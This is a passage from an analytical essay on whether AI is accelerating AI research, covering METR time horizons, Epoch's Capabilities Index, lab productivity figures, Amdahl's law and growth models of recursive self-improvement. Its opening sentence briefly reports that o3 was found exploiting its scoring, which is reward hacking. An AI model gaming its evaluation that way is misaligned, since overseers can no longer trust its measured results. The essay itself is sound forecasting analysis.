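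### Time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that found o3 exploiting its scoring, expresses capability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A simple curve of this kind is:

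chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. If h is four hours, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, 50 percent for a four-hour task and 20 percent for a sixteen-hour task. METR's curves may be steeper or flatter than this because METR estimates the slope for each model.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes an employee half a day. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, like new employees, so someone who knows a project well might need much less time. Real work also tends to have vaguer goals. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the overall quality of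 their work instead of running automatic tests.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

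The values are not all strictly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected an error in its calculations in March.

Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using more tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series and 89 days since 2024. For the period since 2023, the new tasks shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131, according to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.3 if it doubled every seven months, 8 if it doubled every four months, and 17 if it doubled every 89 days.

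Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, whereas difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2024 and early 2025, so they could rise steeply then with only a moderate gain in ability.

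The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the longer tasks to stronger testers, and the public data aren't enough to rule this out.

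Time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's set contains few tasks that long. When a model solves nearly everything, the fitted curve reaches a 50 percent success rate at a task length beyond most of the data, and a few successes or failures can move that point a long way. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the human time for the rest. Mythos Preview's horizon may be 16 hours or far more.

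METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some of these capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

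Horizons in real work may be even shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that real research tasks are messier than METR's and that models can complete only much shorter ones. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. But employees choose which tasks to give an AI and may hand over harder ones as it improves, so its success rate could stay flat while its ability rose.

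### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index partly avoids the shortage of long tasks by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's ability together, using the values that best fit all the scores. Two systems can then be compared on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other systems' scores link their tests.

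The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that it grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. AI doing AI research can hardly explain that change, because Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a likelier cause. The rate has changed little since then, with the best score rising about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. If AI greatly sped up research during 2026, the scores of the best public models do not yet reflect it.

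### Figures from inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published detailed figures about their use of AI. They chose what to measure and took the measurements themselves, and outsiders cannot check most of the results. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

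Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic considers this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much AI contributes to its research and development. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The share was 1 percent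 in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records for the index, so the result would be inflated if those models overrated AI's part in the work.

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test shows a large gain in one kind of engineering, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against expecting the same speed-up in real training runs, which engineers have usually made efficient already.

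OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

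A day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a person's. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures because the steps that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

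### Trials and records of programming work

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took them 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

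The result is out of date as a measure of how much the tools help. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though neither estimate ruled out zero effect. As the tools improved, many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where it helped most.

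*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

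Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. The team's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times. It compares the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues in the same months. Two stricter statistical methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result was clearly different from no effect. But those methods tend to understate a benefit that grows as people gain experience with a tool, as the benefit seemed to do here.

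The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. However, the reversal rate would not capture code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44 percent in those begun since 2022 compared with about 12 percent in older ones. This may help explain the result of METR's first trial, in which programmers worked mostly on large, mature projects they already knew well.

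More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads. Their comparison is a useful check on Anthropic's eightfold figure, because releases are closer than coding activity to what developers are trying to produce.

### Can AI do the research itself?

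The most direct test so far of whether AI can do open-ended AI research gave poor results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

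The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and reported weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

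Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly the same ways, so the software around the first model probably didn't cause the failures. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with them.

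Agents did much better on a research problem with a numerical score. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, they had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model performed only as well as the weak one, and 100 percent meant that it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

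The agents in that experiment could tell after each attempt whether they were getting closer, while those in the test by Kirgis and colleagues had to judge for themselves what would count as an answer. This difference fits METR's finding in November, and would be expected if reinforcement learning works best where a program can check success.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, given the session's outcome, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 made the better suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were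 better only about 20 percent of the time. The models may therefore be useful for catching mistakes but not ready to direct a project.

### Is Anthropic progressing faster?

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and included unreleased models. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to AI. If AI caused between half and all of that increase, AI alone made progress about 1.45 to 1.9 times as fast.

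METR's overall estimate is less precise than the index: an acceleration of about two times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic removed some important findings from the published version, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check all of the reasoning.

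Anthropic had been more cautious in September, when it found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. But its position is closer to METR's than it sounds, because Anthropic's estimate at the time was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi, and METR had newer models to include. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The data are not yet precise enough to distinguish a speed-up of 1.7 times from one of 2 times, and a value near 1.7 would count as a doubling for some purposes but not for others.

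The finding is also hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the best public scores on Epoch's index. But a single company can speed up by catching up with its competitors without changing how fast the industry's best score rises. An acceleration could also appear in unreleased models months before it appears in public ones. Zvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The next year of releases should help settle this, because a lasting doubling of pace would take the public trend well above 15 points a year.

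Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By the time of METR's investigation, users of the best internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Those answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if the staff are right about their own work, that doesn't mean the company is progressing 12 times as fast.

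### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it becomes faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, which is only five times faster.

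| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain for individuals could fit with a 1.9-fold gain for Anthropic if AI makes about 52 percent of the whole process 12 times faster and leaves the rest as slow as before. The rest would include waiting for experiments to run, which depends on compute as well as staff time. But the gain would also be 1.9-fold if AI made 80 percent of the process about 2.5 times faster, in which case the staff are greatly overestimating their gains. The published figures do not show which explanation is closer to the truth.

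Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. The same happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Having AI do the reviews removes the delay, but people then know less about the code they are merging. Choosing research directions is also slow at OpenAI and Anthropic. If an agent does all the engineering for a paper nobody would publish, it hasn't shortened the research by much, because a person still has to find a better idea.

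Amdahl's law applies to a fixed set of tasks, but when AI makes labour cheaper, people also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, however, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes did not bring its next model four years closer. Much of the eightfold increase in code may be similar work that was useful but not urgent enough to do before.

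The share of the work that AI can speed up can also change. If it rose from 80 to 95 percent, the overall speed-up would go from 3.6 to 6.9, even if AI became no faster at any single task. Progress on the remaining slow steps could therefore matter more than further gains in programming. Models have so far done worst on these steps, few of which have automatic checks.

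## Would faster research feed on itself?

Premise 5 of the argument from virtual life is that each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, even if developers add no people or chips. AI could instead make research twice as fast and then leave it at the new pace. Which happens depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Current estimates of these two rates are too close for anyone to say with confidence which is higher.

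### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
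2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, or deliberate prevention.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so much faster.

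The second premise depends on people building the first AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Simulating a brain may not be either, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But if AI comes from machine learning, Chalmers expects people could soon improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

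Chalmers's third premise depends on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the argument's most crucial assumption and says it could fail if, for example, each generation gained only half as much as the last. Walsh describes such a case, in which machines keep improving but never reach twice human ability.

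Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It needs one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as scientific skill. If the link is weak, programming ability could grow explosively while science advanced no faster than before.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument doesn't imply a singularity near 2050, because Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

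### A model of accelerating research

To find out whether the proportionality thesis holds, someone has to measure how fast improvements get harder. Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Applied to AI, it says:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much AI work developers get from a given amount of compute. L is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find as A rises.

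Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do every step of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the results. On fixed hardware, doubling A would double the number of these AI researchers that could run at once. L would then be proportional to A, and the growth rate would be proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

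This ratio, r, is the returns to research. If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.8, the second doubling takes 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as much research as the first. But there are now twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long. If β is 1.25, the second doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long. The table shows both cases.

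| Doubling | Efficiency reached | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25): length | Total time | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8): length | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 3.4 months | 23 months | 12 months | 3.6 years |
| 10th | about 1,000 times | 1.7 months | 35 months | 28.5 months | 12 years |
| 20th | about 1 million times | 13 days | 43 months | 13 years | 82 years |

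In the first case, the doubling times add up to a finite total, 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. At that point the formula gives infinite efficiency. In the second case, progress continues but keeps slowing.

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. Efficiency quadruples in about 11 months in the first and 13 months in the second, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. A small change in one exponent can also reverse the outcome. If β is 0.8 but duplicated work lowers λ to 0.7, r falls from 1.25 to 0.875, and each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before.

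### Where the model breaks down

The equation reaches infinity because it treats research as continuous, with every gain in efficiency instantly speeding up research. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, train a model that uses it and put that model to work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time these steps take the "generation time".

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker works in a similar way. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. The steps in AI development may last months.

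Forethought proves that infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times to shrink towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into that time. If there is a shortest possible generation time, however small, A stays finite at every date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

With r = 1.25, the doublings become shorter than a month after about 39 months, when efficiency has risen roughly 8,000-fold. If developers need at least a month to train and test a new model, and each model is twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would then double once a month. That is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. If each model instead brought a larger gain than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential but still finite. Forethought considers such growth, rather than a mathematical singularity, the default result of a strong feedback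 loop.

Efficiency also has a limit, because any task needs some minimum amount of calculation. Some parts of the software may reach their limit early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip. If kernels now use 50 percent of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient.

Whether progress passes the pace test depends on how many doublings are left before the ceiling and how quickly they come. Ten doublings would take less than three years if r is 1.25, and more than twelve years if r is 0.8.

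### Estimates of r

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues explain that steady growth in these industries takes more and more research.

This shows only that β is above zero, though writers sometimes treat it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years while the number of chip researchers doubles every ten. Each doubling of transistors takes more work than the last, but r is still 5, because output doubles five times for each doubling of effort. This doesn't cause an explosion, because people do the research and better chips don't produce more people. An explosion needs both a high r and machines that can do the research.

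Evidence on software is more relevant. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the returns to research in five areas.

| Area | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 1.28 to 6.90 |
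| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, from the development of the Stockfish program, and its estimate is below 1. But even there the team could not rule out that the pace of progress partly determined the amount of effort, for instance if programmers worked more when progress was easy.

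Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for language models by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In their main estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. The number of staff and the compute available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

That result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. The team's listed estimates for the most advanced models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. With research effort still tripling, r could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing growth rates this way probably greatly overestimated the returns in chess.

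Some of the measured efficiency gain may come from training data that human experts supplied. If so, past estimates overstate r for a loop without people, unless machines can produce equally good data.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The model so far leaves out compute, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. On fixed hardware, a million AI researchers would have no more chips than a thousand. Whether this limit stops the acceleration depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

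Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory responds by using 2 percent more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. When compute is fixed, adding labour can raise output without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but output levels off if it is below 1. The table shows how research output changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs are equally important at the start.

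| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the feedback loop depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If it is exactly 1 and compute accounts for half of research output, r must be above 2. If it is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers alone would then already be enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

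They estimated the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

But researchers may learn little about a large model from experiments on a small one. In a second version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford. The leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra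 experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Lacking a better figure, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort their results, especially the second. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

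AI systems doing research might also need less computing power if they learned more from each experiment. A team that can predict how a full-sized model will behave from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-sized test. If AI keeps getting better at such predictions, the number of useful experiments could grow on fixed hardware, but if it is no better than people at them, the advantage stays constant and doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

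Training compute may set a separate limit. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improved algorithms had helped large training runs much more than small ones. If better algorithms only help when compute keeps growing, a burst of discoveries on fixed hardware would soon stop making models more capable. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected training runs to keep growing and looked for methods suited to large ones. With fixed hardware, they would have reason to look for other kinds.

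A laboratory could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### More researchers or better ones

Even with plenty of compute for experiments, more AI researchers may not achieve what better ones could. The standard model measures all research in the same units, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

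Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, there are more AI researchers, but they are still held up by the tasks that people must do. Improving capability alone spreads the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. Research keeps accelerating only if both improve quickly enough.

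If AI can do 80 percent of research tasks and its labour is unlimited, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to five times. With Tadepalli's value for the degree of substitution between tasks, the limit is about 62 times, because more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others. The remaining human work therefore matters a great deal, but how much depends on the degree of substitution, which is hard to measure.

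He estimates the returns to research separately for capability and efficiency, and both must be above 1. For capability he gets 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, using the growth of METR's time horizons and the spread of human completion times across tasks. For efficiency he gets 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of draws.

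That percentage is not the probability of a technological singularity. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make acceleration less likely. It also relies on time horizons, which mostly leave out research judgement, so capability could be weaker than the time horizons suggest.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model would. Of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, 85 percent led to an explosion, compared with none of the fifth with the slowest.

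### Walsh's objections

Walsh objects to Chalmers's second premise because being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. People's raw scores on intelligence tests, for example, have risen only slowly over the last century, and raising one's own score is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

Machines have advantages here because developers can copy a model, change the copy and test it within days, which nobody can do with a brain. Chalmers's version of the argument also needs only one ability that helps create more of itself. Programming is one candidate. Models have become very good at it since Walsh wrote in 2016, and they now improve the code that trains other models. Walsh's objection remains plausible for choosing research questions and judging results, where the evidence for machine ability is much weaker.

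He also doubts that human-level intelligence is a tipping point, since it is one range on a long scale from cockroaches upwards. In the growth model, acceleration doesn't have to start at that level. It begins when AI adds enough research effort to outpace the growing difficulty of the work, which could happen while machines are still worse than people at many things, or long after they are better. Chalmers likewise allows that self-improvement could in principle start below the human level.

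The subject may also get harder. Walsh cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that deeper understanding of natural systems requires ever more specialised knowledge. In the growth model, this is a high value of β. The estimates of r already include any braking so far, but they can't show whether the effect will grow stronger. A field's r could be above 1 today and fall below 1 once researchers have made the easier discoveries.

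Some problems also become harder as they grow, much faster than computers improve. If each additional item in a problem doubles the work, a thousandfold gain in efficiency allows only ten more items. But this limit usually applies to exact solutions in the worst case, and as Walsh acknowledges, AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice. No one knows whether good shortcuts exist for the problems that matter in AI research.

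Sceptics could add that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability. But how modest a gain looks depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Forethought points out that the same progress could equally count as exponential, because each fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. Measuring efficiency in units of compute avoids this ambiguity, but does not show how much more intelligent the machines become.

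### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure how strong the feedback is now, while AI does only part of the research. They follow one improvement around the loop, using Epoch's Capabilities Index to measure what models can do:

1. Software efficiency doubles, which raises the index by about 4.5 points.
2. The more capable models add to research effort by some percentage for each point.
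3. With r at about 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort.

The loop sustains itself if the second step at least doubles research effort. That requires a gain of about 15 percent for each point on the index.

The team estimates that the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which is about what 9 percent per point gives when compounded over 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds only 48 percent to research effort. Without more people or chips, progress would slow, and the next doubling would take about 35 percent longer than the last.

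The true response may be even weaker, because the staff's estimates probably overstate the effect on research as a whole. If research effort rose only 1.9-fold over the same 16 points, in line with METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace, the gain would be about 4 percent per point. Naam found that AI's success on real research tasks inside OpenAI has grown slowly, which also suggests a weak response.

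This result again depends on how fast efficiency grows. At the highest estimate, tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would be enough.

The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the benefits of AI were rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, for example, each would have added 19 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a METR research note (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

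If the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of a training run's compute, Amdahl's law again applies, and overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of network.

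An acceleration could also remain narrow. The loop can continue as long as models get better at improving algorithms, even if they make little progress in work that is harder to check. Chalmers raised this possibility when he asked how one exploding ability would be linked to others. AI could then produce a stream of results in mathematics and software while medicine and manufacturing changed at about their usual speed. That would be a limited intelligence explosion, but it would fail the pace test.

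AI progress can also feed on itself through money, because more capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, experiments and training data. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can accelerate if the software loop and these economic loops have a combined strength above 1, even if neither does alone. By their figures, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to add more than 0.44. The economic loops act more slowly because companies first have to build the data centres and find the power to run them.

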